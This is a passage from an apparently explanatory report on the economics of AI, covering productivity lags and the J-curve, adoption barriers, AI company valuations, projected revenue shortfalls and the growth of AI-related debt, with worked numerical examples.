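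The table compares his estimates of how much each technology contributed to growth. The steam figures are for growth in output per worker, and the electricity and computer figures are for growth in total output. The early figure for electricity is calculated from his averages for 1899–1929 and 1919–29.

| Technology | Early contribution (points a year) | Largest contribution (points a year) | Main reason for the wait |
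|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 0.01 (1760–1800) | 0.38 (1850–70) | Early engines cost too much to run |
| Electricity, US | About 0.35 (1899–1919) | 0.98 (1919–29) | Old factories still worked and new ones needed a new layout |
| Computers, US | 0.69 (1974–90) | 1.86 (1996–2000) | Few computers at first, then slow reorganisation |

Three cases can't establish how long AI will take, especially as historians study these technologies because they succeeded. The delays also depend on the starting date. Four years have passed since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but researchers have worked on AI since the 1950s. Any trend is towards faster and larger effects. In Leicester, Bailey cited a later estimate by Crafts that by 2006 computing and communications had raised productivity by as much in total as steam had over roughly a century. Bailey credits better education, better finance and government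 support for research for this.

Even when productivity rises, wages may not follow for some time. In Sheffield, Bailey pointed out that real wages in Britain stagnated until the 1840s, although productivity growth had picked up during the Industrial Revolution. After factories adopted electricity, by contrast, real wages and demand for skilled workers rose more quickly. He made no firm prediction for AI, because AI can replace people in some tasks while creating new tasks or increasing demand for their work in others.

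### The productivity J-curve

A company can look less productive while it reorganises around a new technology. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) attribute this to mismeasurement in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a research brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Firms spend money and staff time on training, new procedures and redesigned products. These are investments, like buying a machine, but they mostly don't appear as assets in company accounts or as output in national statistics.

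Suppose a company employs 100 people and produces goods worth £10 million a year. It then takes ten employees off their normal work for a year to rebuild its ordering system around AI.

| | Before | While reorganising | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| People reorganising | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Recorded output | £10.0m | £9.0m | £10.3m |
| Value of the unrecorded work | £0 | £1.0m | £0 |
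| Recorded output per worker | £100,000 | £90,000 | £103,000 |
| Output per worker with the unrecorded work | £100,000 | £100,000 | £103,000 |

In the middle year, recorded productivity falls by 10%, even though the staff produce as much as before if the new system is counted as output. The next year, recorded productivity rises by 14%, although the true rise is 3%. On a graph, recorded productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

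Statisticians can overstate total factor productivity even after the jump. If the £1 million system has to earn £150,000 a year to cover its cost, half of the extra £300,000 is an ordinary return on the investment. Someone who doesn't know about the investment will think the company is getting the whole £300,000 from the same inputs.

For a whole economy, Syverson gives a short formula, which assumes that hidden and ordinary capital grow at the same rate:

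True growth = (1 − h) × measured growth + h × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital)

Growth on the left and measured growth on the right both refer to total factor productivity, and h is hidden investment as a share of all output. Suppose h is 5%, measured growth is 0.5% a year, capital grows by 3% a year, and hidden investment grows by 20% a year. True growth is then 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 17%, or about 1.3%. If hidden investment later grows by only 1% a year, true growth is about 0.4%, slightly below the measured rate. The error therefore comes mainly from rapid growth in hidden investment. If companies invest a large but steady share of their output, as American firms have long done with research and development, the two mistakes roughly cancel out.

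The effect can be large. In the working paper behind the brief, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) estimated that by the end of 2017, true total factor productivity in the United States was 15.9% above the official measure. This gap had built up over several decades, mostly because of software. Hidden investment does not explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. Syverson found that correcting for it makes the slowdown bigger, because the official figures missed more growth before the slowdown than during it.

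These estimates depend on share prices. The researchers look at how much more investors will pay for a company that owns an extra dollar of computer equipment. If that is far more than a dollar, they conclude that the company must have built something valuable around the equipment. An earlier study put the figure at around $12, and they use $10. The method is reasonable when share prices are roughly right over the long run. But if investors were overpaying for AI companies, it would measure hidden investment in AI poorly, because the overpayment would look like a hidden asset.

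In the 2018 estimate, the effects for AI itself were small but growing. Syverson later did a rough calculation for Australia, where companies were expected to invest $1.9 billion in AI in 2022. If every dollar came with five dollars of hidden investment, GDP would have been about 0.4% higher than the official figure. The five-to-one ratio is an assumption, but the calculation gives an idea of how much the statistics could miss even at an early stage.

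The J-curve could also lower the Bank's survey estimate of 0.5%, because executives were asked about sales per employee, which a half-finished reorganisation doesn't increase. Companies that are training staff and rebuilding their systems may therefore have made more progress than their answers suggest.

Some of the early dip may be a real loss, though. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, cites US Census Bureau data showing that industrial firms that adopted AI had production disruptions at first, and that most of them improved later. A company that halts a production line to install a new system loses that output, regardless of how accountants measure it. Bailey said similarly in Sheffield that productivity may slow while people experiment, and that he was still at that stage with AI himself.

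A failed investment looks the same at first as the start of a J-curve, which weakens the J-curve as an argument about the future. If the company in the table had built an ordering system that nobody could use, its recorded output would also have dropped to £9 million. A disappointing figure today is therefore compatible with a large gain later, but not evidence of one. The theory becomes more convincing if companies that reorganised early start to pull ahead of similar companies that didn't.

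### What has to be in place before firms use AI widely

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which the FPC published in July, describes more concretely what could hold AI back. AI companies need to build and finance enough infrastructure. The models must be reliable and affordable, and businesses must be confident enough to change how they work.

Infrastructure means data centres and what goes into them, including chips, memory, cooling equipment, electricity and water. The Bank points out that much of the semiconductor industry is in East Asia and that a few specialised companies dominate many stages of production. A problem at one of these companies could delay projects around the world. Data centres can also wait a long time for a grid connection, and there may not be enough workers to build them.

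Large gains now also depend on outside finance. According to the Bank, 2025 was the first year in which AI companies needed to invest more than their businesses generated in cash. If lenders and shareholders lost confidence, these companies would have to build less, and customers might face higher prices or limits on use. That could slow adoption even if the models kept improving.

Reliability matters more for long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the whole task only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore turn a demonstration into something a business can use, which is one reason adoption could speed up suddenly. Systems that notice and correct their own mistakes do better than this calculation implies, and the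 Bank says that recent models have improved at doing so.

Cost and reliability also affect each other. Imagine that an insurer pays staff £12 to handle a simple claim. An AI system does it for £3, and checking each result takes £5 of staff time. If the system is right 80% of the time and staff redo the rest, the average cost is £3 + £5 + 20% of £12, or £10.40, a saving of 13%. If it is right only half the time, the average cost rises to £14, more than the insurer would pay without it. The Bank adds that long tasks with many steps of reasoning can use so much computing power that they are too expensive for wide use, even when the model is capable of them.

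Finally, managers need to trust the technology. An insurer might test an AI system on old claims, then let it handle small new ones, and only later rely on it for large ones. Each trial takes time because some mistakes emerge only when a customer complains or a regulator asks questions. The Bank expects that AI could be technically capable of a job for some time before its developers earn much from it.

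Bailey thinks the largest gains usually come from new products and activities, which need further inventions, and less from automating what people already do. He also warned in Sheffield that an early invention can at first make an old way of working more common. In the nineteenth century, the city's first industrial advances led to more craft work in small domestic workshops. An office that uses AI to write more reports might be doing something similar, when a better use would be to identify unnecessary reports.

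### The case for faster gains

The strongest reason to expect a shorter wait is that adopting AI takes much less upfront investment from users than adopting electricity did. A factory owner in 1900 had to pay for motors and wiring, and eventually for a new building. An accountant who wants to use AI already has a computer and an internet connection. The AI companies pay for the data centres and rent out access to them, so a small business can start immediately, pay for what it uses and stop if the system doesn't help. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the beginning, without waiting for an old factory to wear out.

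AI is also improving much faster than steam did. METR, an independent research organisation, measures progress by how long the software tasks that AI can complete would take a human expert. According to the Bank's July report, the best models could complete tasks of a few seconds in 2020 and several hours in 2025. In March 2025 METR estimated that this task length had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 it had shortened its estimate to about four months for the period since 2023. The latest models in the Bank's report could complete 16-hour tasks half the time.

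The length of the tasks models can complete grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. At the faster pace, models would go from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour ones, about a month of full-time work, in just over 13 months. If a company designs its procedures around the limits of today's models, those procedures may be out of date before it finishes training its staff.

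This progress weakens the comparison with steam in particular. Steam took so long mainly because engineers needed decades to build an efficient engine, whereas Bailey says a new AI model now lasts only three to four months before a better one replaces it. He also thinks AI could help people turn an idea into a working product by planning, testing and carrying out the work with less human effort. If so, AI could speed up the kind of reorganisation that delayed the benefits of electricity and computers. For example, an AI agent that can move a company's records into a new system, test that system and write the training manual removes some of the work that once took a project team months.

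METR's figures are a limited guide to the whole economy. They cover software tasks, where a computer can often check the answer quickly, and most businesses couldn't rely on a 50% success rate without checking the work. Even if a model writes a month's worth of code in a day, the project may still be delayed until a client decides what the code should do. But if task lengths keep doubling this fast, models may soon routinely complete tasks they now fail half the time. Most industries also rely on software, so the gains could spread beyond technology companies.

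People have taken up AI quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that AI has spread faster among working-age American adults than the internet or personal computers had at similar times after reaching a mass market. In the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, more than half of the working-age population uses AI. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), based on a survey of workers in South Korea, found that 51.8% used generative AI for their jobs.

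AI use is much lower in some other countries. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that the share of workers using generative AI ranged from under 3% to 25% across 35 European countries, and cites 43% for American workers by early 2026. Differences between surveys may explain some of this variation, but not a gap as large as the one within Europe. Younger people, better-educated people and workers in jobs that suit AI use it more, so its early benefits are likely to be uneven too.

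Even where AI use is high, firms may have changed little about how they work. Electricity supplied just over half of the power in American factories by 1919, but most of the productivity gain came later. Factory owners used their first electric motors to run their existing setup a little more cheaply, and many companies today may be using AI the same way. That would fit the light use that executives reported in the four-country survey.

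On balance, the history gives good reason to expect a delay, but little reason to think it will last 40 or 80 years. AI's users still have to redesign jobs, check results and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and faster models shorten only part of that work. But these users don't have to wait for an efficient engine or replace their buildings.

Annual growth depends heavily on how long the gains take to arrive. Suppose AI could eventually do a fifth of all the work in the economy, and the people it freed found equally productive things to do. Output per worker would then rise by 25%. If this took five years, it would add about 4.6% a year to output per worker, more than twice the 2.0 percentage points of annual productivity growth that Britain lost after the financial crisis, on Bailey's figures. If it took 25 years, it would add about 0.9% a year, less than half of what was lost.

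## What profits and growth do AI share prices assume?

Investors put a price on AI's future profits every trading day, without waiting for productivity statistics, and in the autumn of 2026 they lowered it sharply. Nvidia, which designs many of the chips in AI data centres, reached a market value of $5.84 trillion in early October, according to Cedar News' *Nvidia Loses About $2.5 Trillion in Market Value in 45 Days* (2026). By 20 November it was worth about $3.31 trillion, 43% less.

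### What the companies are worth

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. These are some of the largest market values, with Apple's included for comparison.

| Date (2026) | Company | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Nvidia | $5.84 trillion (peak) |
| 30 October | Apple | $5.03 trillion |
| 30 October | Nvidia | $4.93 trillion |
| 12 November | Nvidia and Microsoft | About $4 trillion each |
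| 18 November | Anthropic | $1.5 trillion |
| 20 November | Nvidia | $3.31 trillion |
| 23 November | Nvidia | About $4.3 trillion |

Doubts about AI explain only some of these moves. The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (2026) attributed Apple's move into first place in October to investors who worried about AI spending and saw Apple as safer. The next fall had more to do with Nvidia's management, and *Nvidia Is Back Below $4 Trillion, and Microsoft Just Passed It* (Ehsan, 2026) linked it to a late-night report of boardroom turmoil. On 23 November, Nvidia gained more than $950 billion in a day after reinstating Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to *Nvidia Market Cap Adds Almost $1Trln After Huang's Return* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. That rise of nearly 30% came without any new evidence of how much AI helps businesses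 such as law offices and insurers.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was a private company until November. The top of the price range for its first public share sale valued it at $1.4 trillion, though some people had suggested $2 trillion only weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Anthropic eventually sold the shares at $83 each, above the range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

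In its July stability report, the Bank of England found that AI companies accounted for about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 is itself about half the value of the world's stock market, so these companies make up roughly a quarter of the world total. Someone with £10,000 in a fund that tracks global shares therefore has about £2,500 in these companies, perhaps without having chosen to invest in AI.

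The Bank's "half" counts the entire value of each company on its list of AI companies, including any part that comes from phones, advertising or online shopping. Much of that value would remain if AI disappointed investors. The Bank built the list from the holdings of AI-focused investment funds, and its comparison with 2022 uses the companies that were in the index in June 2026. If the funds mostly hold companies that have done well since 2022, some of the increase comes from choosing companies after they had risen. Even so, a doubling is too large for the method alone to explain.

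### The CAPE ratio

A price-to-earnings ratio based on a single year can mislead, because profits rise in booms and fall in recessions. The cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, or CAPE, divides the share price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years. If an index stands at 6,000 and its companies earned an average of 150 a year on the same scale, its CAPE is 40.

Dividing the same numbers the other way round, 150 by 6,000, gives a yield of 2.5%. The excess CAPE yield is this figure minus what a government bond pays after inflation. If the bond pays 2%, the excess is only 0.5 percentage points, so shareholders are accepting a lot of extra risk for little extra return. A low excess yield therefore means that shares are expensive compared with bonds.

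In July the Bank of England reported that the excess CAPE yield on the S&P 500 was edging down towards levels last seen in the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in 2000. AI companies were only part of the reason, since the yield was still around its lowest since 2007 without the 30 most AI-related shares. American shares in general looked expensive, so a fall in the market wouldn't prove that investors had lost faith in AI.

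CAPE makes fast-growing companies look more expensive because the profits they made eight or ten years ago lower the average. Suppose two companies both trade at 20 times their latest annual profit. If the first has increased its profits by 5% a year, its CAPE is about 25. If the second has increased them by 20% a year, its CAPE is about 40. The Bank acknowledges that traditional measures don't usually capture the long-term growth investors expect from AI companies.

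CAPE is also not much use for timing the market. A high ratio can come down because prices fall, or because profits rise for years while prices stay flat. To judge whether a high price makes sense, an investor has to make an assumption about future profits.

### What a price says about future cash

The usual way to value a company is to add up the cash it will produce for its owners in future, discounted for the wait. This cash is what remains after the company has paid for its running costs and investment, so it can be far less than reported profit when the company is building a lot of data centres.

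A simple version needs four numbers. C is the cash in the first year of payment, r is the annual return that investors require, g is the annual growth rate of the cash, and T is the delay in years:

Value = C / (r − g) ÷ (1 + r)^T

The first part is the sum of an endless series. Without a delay, the first year's cash is worth C/(1 + r) today and the second year's is worth C(1 + g)/(1 + r)². Each later term is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). If g is below r, the terms shrink and add up to C/(r − g). A delay moves the whole series back by T years, which divides its value today by (1 + r)ᵀ.

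A hypothetical company produces $10 billion in its first year and 6% more each year after that, and its investors require a 10% return.

| Case | Calculation | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash on time, 6% growth | 10 / 0.04 | $250 billion | – |
| Three-year delay | 250 / 1.1³ | $188 billion | −25% |
| 5% growth | 10 / 0.05 | $200 billion | −20% |
| Three-year delay and 5% growth | 200 / 1.1³ | $150 billion | −40% |

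A three-year delay and a one-percentage-point cut in growth together remove two-fifths of the value. The value is this sensitive to small changes because most of it comes from cash far in the future. In the first case, cash from after the tenth year accounts for 69% of the value.

The required return matters just as much. If investors require an 11% return instead of 10%, perhaps because government bonds pay more, the first company's value also falls by 20%. AI shares could therefore fall even if AI developed exactly as investors expected.

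A real delay could reduce the company's value by more or less than 25%. The formula assumes that the company spends nothing while it waits. If it had to spend an extra $10 billion a year for those three years to keep its models competitive, the loss would grow to about 35%. The loss would be smaller for a company like Microsoft, which has other businesses. If half its value came from products that don't depend on AI, a 25% cut to the AI half would reduce the total by only 12.5%.

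Investors can also run the formula backwards, from a price to the cash that would justify it. This is what a value of $1.5 trillion, the price of Anthropic's share sale, would require with 6% growth:

| Required return | Cash in the first year, if it starts now | Cash in the first year, if it starts five years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 billion | $97 billion |
| 12% | $90 billion | $159 billion |

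Growth of 6% a year for ever is unrealistic, because the company would eventually outgrow the economy. Analysts usually assume a period of much faster growth followed by slower growth, which lowers the cash needed at the start. The table is a rough guide to scale. At this price, investors expect Anthropic to become one of the most profitable companies in the world, and each year they wait for those profits raises the amount it must eventually earn.

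### Who would keep the gains

AI could make the whole economy more productive and still earn its makers very little. For example, an AI system might save an accountancy firm £2,000 a month for each accountant and cost its supplier £100 to run. A supplier with no competitors could charge nearly £2,000. If a second supplier offers an equally good system, the two can undercut each other until the price is not far above £100. The accountancy firm then keeps almost all of the £2,000 saving.

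The accounting firm may not keep the benefit for long either. Rivals will have bought the same system, and some will cut their fees to win clients, so the benefit passes to clients as cheaper accounts. Economists would call this a success because people get more for their money, but an investor who paid for the AI supplier's future profits would disagree, because the benefit has gone to the clients instead of the supplier.

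Open-weight models add to the pressure, because users don't have to pay the developer. Suppose an open model saves the firm £1,800 a month per accountant and costs £100 to run, a net saving of £1,700. The maker of the closed model that saves £2,000 can then charge at most £300. If the open model improves until it saves £1,950, that maximum drops to £150, even though the closed model is no worse than before.

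This is why the narrowing gap between open and closed models, which the FPC discussed in September as a security matter, also matters for share prices. ServerNews adds that open models usually need less powerful hardware, which could hurt the companies that sell the most expensive chips. It also says AI companies might instead raise their prices to support their valuations and pay for more equipment. They can do that only while customers lack a good alternative.

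Competitors can also overtake the leading AI companies, which is the worry behind Bailey's complaint that markets have priced every company as a winner. When customers switch to a better AI supplier, the old supplier's shareholders may lose most of their money, even though the customers lose little. Profits could also shift among the businesses that use AI. Bain's *AI puts $4.7 trillion of profits at stake* (2026) predicts winners and losers across many industries by 2035. Profits "at stake" include those that one company takes from another, so the $4.7 trillion isn't a forecast of new profit or of AI companies' profit.

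Some AI companies may keep a good share of the gains from AI, because few can afford to train the most capable models or build the largest data centres. A bank that has connected an AI system to its records and trained thousands of staff on it will also hesitate to change supplier to save a few per cent. The research firm Gartner expects AI supply to become materially more concentrated by the end of the decade, which would make it easier for the surviving companies to raise prices. But concentration would help only those survivors, and investors today also own shares in the other companies.

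### How much revenue would repay the investment

Two widely reported estimates compare spending on AI infrastructure with the revenue it might bring in. One, from the consultancy Bain & Company, is described in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026). Bain expects spending on AI infrastructure, including upgrades to existing equipment, to reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031. It assumes that this spending will equal about 25% of the industry's revenue, in line with trends among cloud providers, so revenue would have to be about $6 trillion a year.

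Bain thinks existing kinds of AI product could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of that, with $200 billion to $400 billion from consumers, through subscriptions and advertising, and $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion from businesses. At least $4.2 trillion would have to come from elsewhere. Bain suggests up to about $200 billion from chatbots that replace web search, $400 billion from self-driving vehicles and other automation, and $900 billion from robots and industrial simulations, which add up to $1.5 trillion. The remaining $2.7 trillion, almost half of the overall total, would have to come from products that do not exist yet, such as new kinds of drug discovery or battery materials.

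This requires much more than saving office workers some time. In *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout*, Bain's article on the estimate, Quinn (2026) also argues that higher productivity alone won't justify the investment. According to Dina, paying for it would mean adding about 1 percentage point to the world's annual growth rate. That is five to ten times what the Bank of England thinks AI has recently added to productivity growth in Britain, though it is close to the 0.9 points a year that British firms expect over the next three years.

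The answer depends heavily on the 25% assumption. If AI companies could safely spend 40% of their revenue on infrastructure, they would need $3.75 trillion a year. The spending forecast matters even more. A year earlier, Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the need at $2 trillion a year by 2030 and the shortfall at $800 billion. According to Mitchell's *AI demands could drive USD $500 billion annual data centre spend* (2025), the $2 trillion was based on annual spending of $500 billion, so Bain used the same 25% ratio. The revenue requirement tripled in a year because the spending forecast tripled.

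In October, Gartner (2026) calculated that data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total through 2030 to cover announced spending, financing costs and a 12% annual return on the capital they had invested. Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*).

On Gartner's assumptions, data-centre owners would receive no more than 30% of what customers spend on AI, and the companies that sell models, applications and services would take the rest. If the owners' 30% came to $3.6 trillion, customers would be spending about $12 trillion in all. If their share of that spending were 50%, the owners would receive $6 trillion, which would cut the gap roughly in half. So a company could profit from AI software while the owner of the data centre where it runs made a loss.

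| | Bain, 2025 | Bain, 2026 | Gartner, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Yearly, by 2030 | Yearly, by 2031 | Total, through 2030 |
| Infrastructure spending | $0.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $7.5 trillion (from 2025) |
| Revenue needed | $2 trillion | $6 trillion | $8.5 trillion |
| Revenue expected | About $1.2 trillion | $1.2–1.8 trillion from existing products | At most $3.6 trillion |
| Shortfall | $0.8 trillion | At least $4.2 trillion | $4.9 trillion |

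The last two shortfalls are similar in size only by coincidence, and neither confirms the other. One is for a single year and the other is for several years combined. Bain counts the whole industry's revenue, while Gartner counts only the part that supports data centres.

Both firms have a commercial interest in large, memorable numbers, though that doesn't make their estimates wrong. Bain advises companies on how to use AI, and its *Technology Report 2026* (2026) tells executives that success depends on who can put AI to work fastest. If only new products can cover AI's huge costs, companies have a good reason to hire consultants to help invent them. Gartner sells research and advice to companies that buy or make technology, and it used its warning to tell product managers to prepare for suppliers to merge or disappear. The Bank of England, which sells no such services, listed the assumptions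 behind AI companies' earnings forecasts in July but gave no figure for the revenue they would need.

A shortfall of this kind is not a forecast of losses, because companies have not yet spent most of the money. If customers want less AI than expected, companies can cancel later data centres, and the revenue they need will fall along with the spending. Gartner says that if companies keep spending at their current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of investment could face write-downs by the end of 2030. A write-down records in the accounts that an asset is worth less than its owner paid.

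Gartner says the investment will not earn the 12% return before the end of 2032, though it does not rule out a later payoff. For shareholders, this wait is the T in the formula. If a company's share price assumed the same returns three years earlier, and they arrived on Gartner's date instead, the company would be worth about a quarter less than its price. The wait would be hardest on smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds, because they lack the other income that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet can draw on.

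### The case that prices are reasonable

One defence of current prices is that AI companies' profits have risen along with their shares. If a company's share price and profits both double, a buyer still pays the same for each pound of profit. The Bank of England says continuing good news about earnings drove part of the rise in share prices between December 2025 and July 2026 and led analysts to raise their forecasts. City AM also credited strong results from companies such as Nvidia for the rise in American shares after March. By contrast, many companies whose shares soared in the dot-com years had never made a profit.

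Share prices have risen fastest among makers of AI hardware. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained 97% in the first half of 2026. These companies' customers also keep planning to buy more. In December 2025, analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend less than $600 billion on capital investment in 2028, and by July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion. The hyperscalers know how much computing power their own customers are asking for, and they would have good reason to slow down if they were struggling to sell what they had already built.

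Current profits are weaker evidence than they look, though, because much of the AI industry's income comes from its own investment. When a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips that cost $40 billion to make, the chip company records a $60 billion profit immediately. The cloud company spreads its $100 billion cost over the life of the chips, so if they last five years, it records only $20 billion in the first year. Together, the two companies report $40 billion more profit that year, even if no customer has paid to use the chips. If no customer ever does, the companies will have lost a combined $40 billion by the end of the fifth year.

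The example is extreme, because real customers do pay for AI. But it explains how profits can grow quickly during a building boom, whether or not the buildings eventually make money. Profits also depend on how long the chips are assumed to last. If they wear out or become obsolete in three years, the cloud company's annual cost is $33 billion instead of $20 billion. The Bank describes the evidence on chip life as mixed. Shortages have kept older chips in demand, which suggests a longer life, but rapid improvement in new chips could shorten it.

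As well as using CAPE, the Bank compared share prices with the profits that analysts expect S&P 500 companies to make over the next three years. This measure accounts for expected growth, so it avoids CAPE's main flaw. Like CAPE, it showed an unusually small reward for owning shares. Prices in July were therefore high even if the analysts were right about those three years, and investors were relying on later growth or accepting a lower return.

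A better defence of high prices rests on uncertainty about what AI companies will be worth. Say a company has a 20% chance of being worth $5 trillion in today's money and an 80% chance of being worth $500 billion. Its average value is $1.4 trillion (20% of $5 trillion plus 80% of $500 billion), which is a fair price given what anyone could know. Four times out of five, the shares will still lose almost two-thirds of their value, and people will call it a bubble. The argument suits AI well because its effects could range from modest to enormous, while shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares.

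The argument works for one company at a time. If only one of several rivals can win, their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%, and neither can their market shares. A share price that makes sense at a 20% chance is too high at 10%, and investors who value each company separately can easily assume chances that add up to more than 100%. It is hard to tell how far they have done this, because nobody knows whether AI will have one winner or several.

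Investors do at least seem willing to change their minds. They cut Nvidia's market value by more than $2 trillion in the autumn, and those who bought into Anthropic did so at a valuation well below the $2 trillion circulating a few weeks earlier, though above what the company had first asked. The measures that the Bank published in July may therefore overstate how expensive AI shares were by late November. The speed of the falls is less reassuring. Nvidia lost 43% of its value in 45 days, and its products and customers can't have changed that much in that time, so a large part of its value must rest on expectations that investors are quite ready to revise.

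## What would happen if the gains came late or fell short?

A large fall in AI shares would make investors poorer, but much of the harm to Britain would probably come through more expensive borrowing. In July 2026 Bank of England staff modelled a scenario in which American shares lost 45% of their value. In that scenario UK GDP fell by 2.2 percentage points, and costlier credit caused half of the fall. The Bank concluded that British banks could withstand such a shock. Since then AI companies have borrowed much more, and in November the Bank warned that trouble in one market had become more likely to spread to others.

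### Why debt makes timing matter

Lenders expect interest from the start, even if revenue is late, while shareholders can wait for profits. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion at 9% a year to build a data centre, and its customers arrive two years late. It has to find $900 million a year from other sources until they do. If it borrows the interest too, it owes $11.9 billion by the time they arrive, and its interest bill has risen to about $1.07 billion a year. If it had raised the money by selling shares, its shareholders would be unhappy about the delay, but no lender could force it into bankruptcy over missed interest payments.

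Debt also magnifies shareholders' losses, because lenders have the first claim on whatever the company is worth. In the earlier valuation example, a three-year delay cut a company's value by 25%. Here is what a 25% fall does to a company worth 100, depending on how much it owes.

| Debt | Shareholders' part before | Shareholders' part after | Shareholders' loss | Lenders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
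| 0 | 100 | 75 | 25% | None |
| 40 | 60 | 35 | 42% | None |
| 60 | 40 | 15 | 63% | None |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 6% |

The largest technology companies are near the top of this table. Seven of them together had a little over $800 billion of debt on their balance sheets in mid-2026, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), while Microsoft alone was worth about $4 trillion in November. A delay could therefore cost their shareholders a lot of money while leaving their lenders fairly safe.

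Smaller companies have less room to absorb late or disappointing gains. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, borrowed $2.6 billion on the strength of a contract with Anthropic. It paid 5.5 percentage points above the benchmark US overnight rate, according to debtserious in the newsletter *Weekly Debt Capital Markets Digest*, which adds about $143 million a year in interest. CoreWeave had to raise its offer by at least a percentage point before lenders agreed.

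Investors have also charged more to take risks on Oracle, one of the five hyperscalers. The price of insuring its debt against default rose by 44% within a month of a large round of borrowing, according to The Global Treasurer's *What the $489B AI Debt Wave Means for Treasury Risk* (2026). The annual cost of insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt rose from about $60,000 to $87,000, but investors were still a long way from expecting a default.

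### How much AI companies have borrowed

In October 2025 Bank of England staff asked whether a fall in AI share prices would threaten the financial system. The Bank's *All chips in!* explained that the hyperscalers had so far paid for most of their investment themselves. According to MLex's *More debt financing for AI infrastructure could test financial stability, BOE warns* (2025), the staff thought a fall need not have severe consequences, but that debt, "hidden or otherwise", could make things worse.

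AI companies and their suppliers had borrowed $450 billion in 2026 by early September, more than double the total for all of 2025, as Dina reported. They borrowed because investment was using up their free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid its running costs and bought its equipment. A company that brings in $100 billion after running costs and invests $60 billion has $40 billion to spare. If it raises investment to $110 billion, it has to find $10 billion elsewhere, even though its business is doing as well as before. The Bank of England's July report shows free cash flow falling across the five hyperscalers, with analysts expecting it to fall further.

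Some of the money came from selling shares, including just under $85 billion that Alphabet raised in the second quarter of 2026. Selling shares is safer for the financial system than borrowing because shareholders can't demand their money back. In February, Alphabet also sold a £1 billion bond that it doesn't have to repay for 100 years, according to Fortune (2026).

The hyperscalers mostly borrow in the investment-grade market, where companies with good credit ratings sell bonds. At the end of 2025 they accounted for 3% of the outstanding US dollar debt in that market, but by early May 2026 they had issued more than 15% of the year's new debt. The British bank Barclays expected them to raise $240 billion there over the year, compared with the $150 billion to $170 billion typically raised by the six biggest American banks, which have long been among the main borrowers.

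The change was even greater in the high-yield market, which riskier borrowers use. AI companies made up 1% of a leading index of these bonds at the end of 2025, but 41% of new US issuance in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that replaced old ones. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated that AI's share of private credit lending rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

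Figures for new debt make lenders look more exposed than they are. If AI companies issued $3 billion of the $100 billion of bonds in a market, their share is 3%. If the market then adds $20 billion of bonds in a year and AI companies issue 15% of them, their share of the total rises only to 5%. This is partly why the FPC said in July that modest stocks of debt had contained the risk so far. But after a few more years of borrowing at this rate, those stocks would no longer be modest.

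Lenders had reasons not to worry. Fortune reported in February that staff at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, thought "low debt loads at most technology firms" left room for more borrowing. In July, the Bank of England found that investors had readily bought the new bonds, with little sign that other borrowers were losing out.

Published totals for AI debt differ widely because they count different things.

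| What it counts | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related debt issued worldwide in 2026, to early September | About $450 billion | Bank of England |
| Debt for advanced computing issued in 2026, to October | Over $680 billion | Federal Reserve |
| Bonds from hyperscalers, expected for all of 2026 | Over $305 billion | Bank of England |
| Debt on the balance sheets of seven technology companies, mid-2026 | Over $800 billion | Federal Reserve |
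| Hyperscalers' debts and other commitments, November 2026 | Just over $4 trillion | Bank of England |

The Federal Reserve's $680 billion, which compares with $130 billion for all of 2023, includes some privately sold bonds but omits others, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Adding these totals together would count many bonds twice. All show very fast growth, but nobody has a complete count because some private loans don't appear in any of them.

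### Debt that does not look like debt

The last figure in the table is so large because it includes promises as well as loans. Suppose a technology company wants a $10 billion data centre. It signs a 15-year lease with a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to own the building. The vehicle raises $1 billion from investors and borrows the other $9 billion, and its lenders rely on the rent for repayment. The technology company has not borrowed anything, and its balance sheet usually shows no debt for the building until the lease begins.

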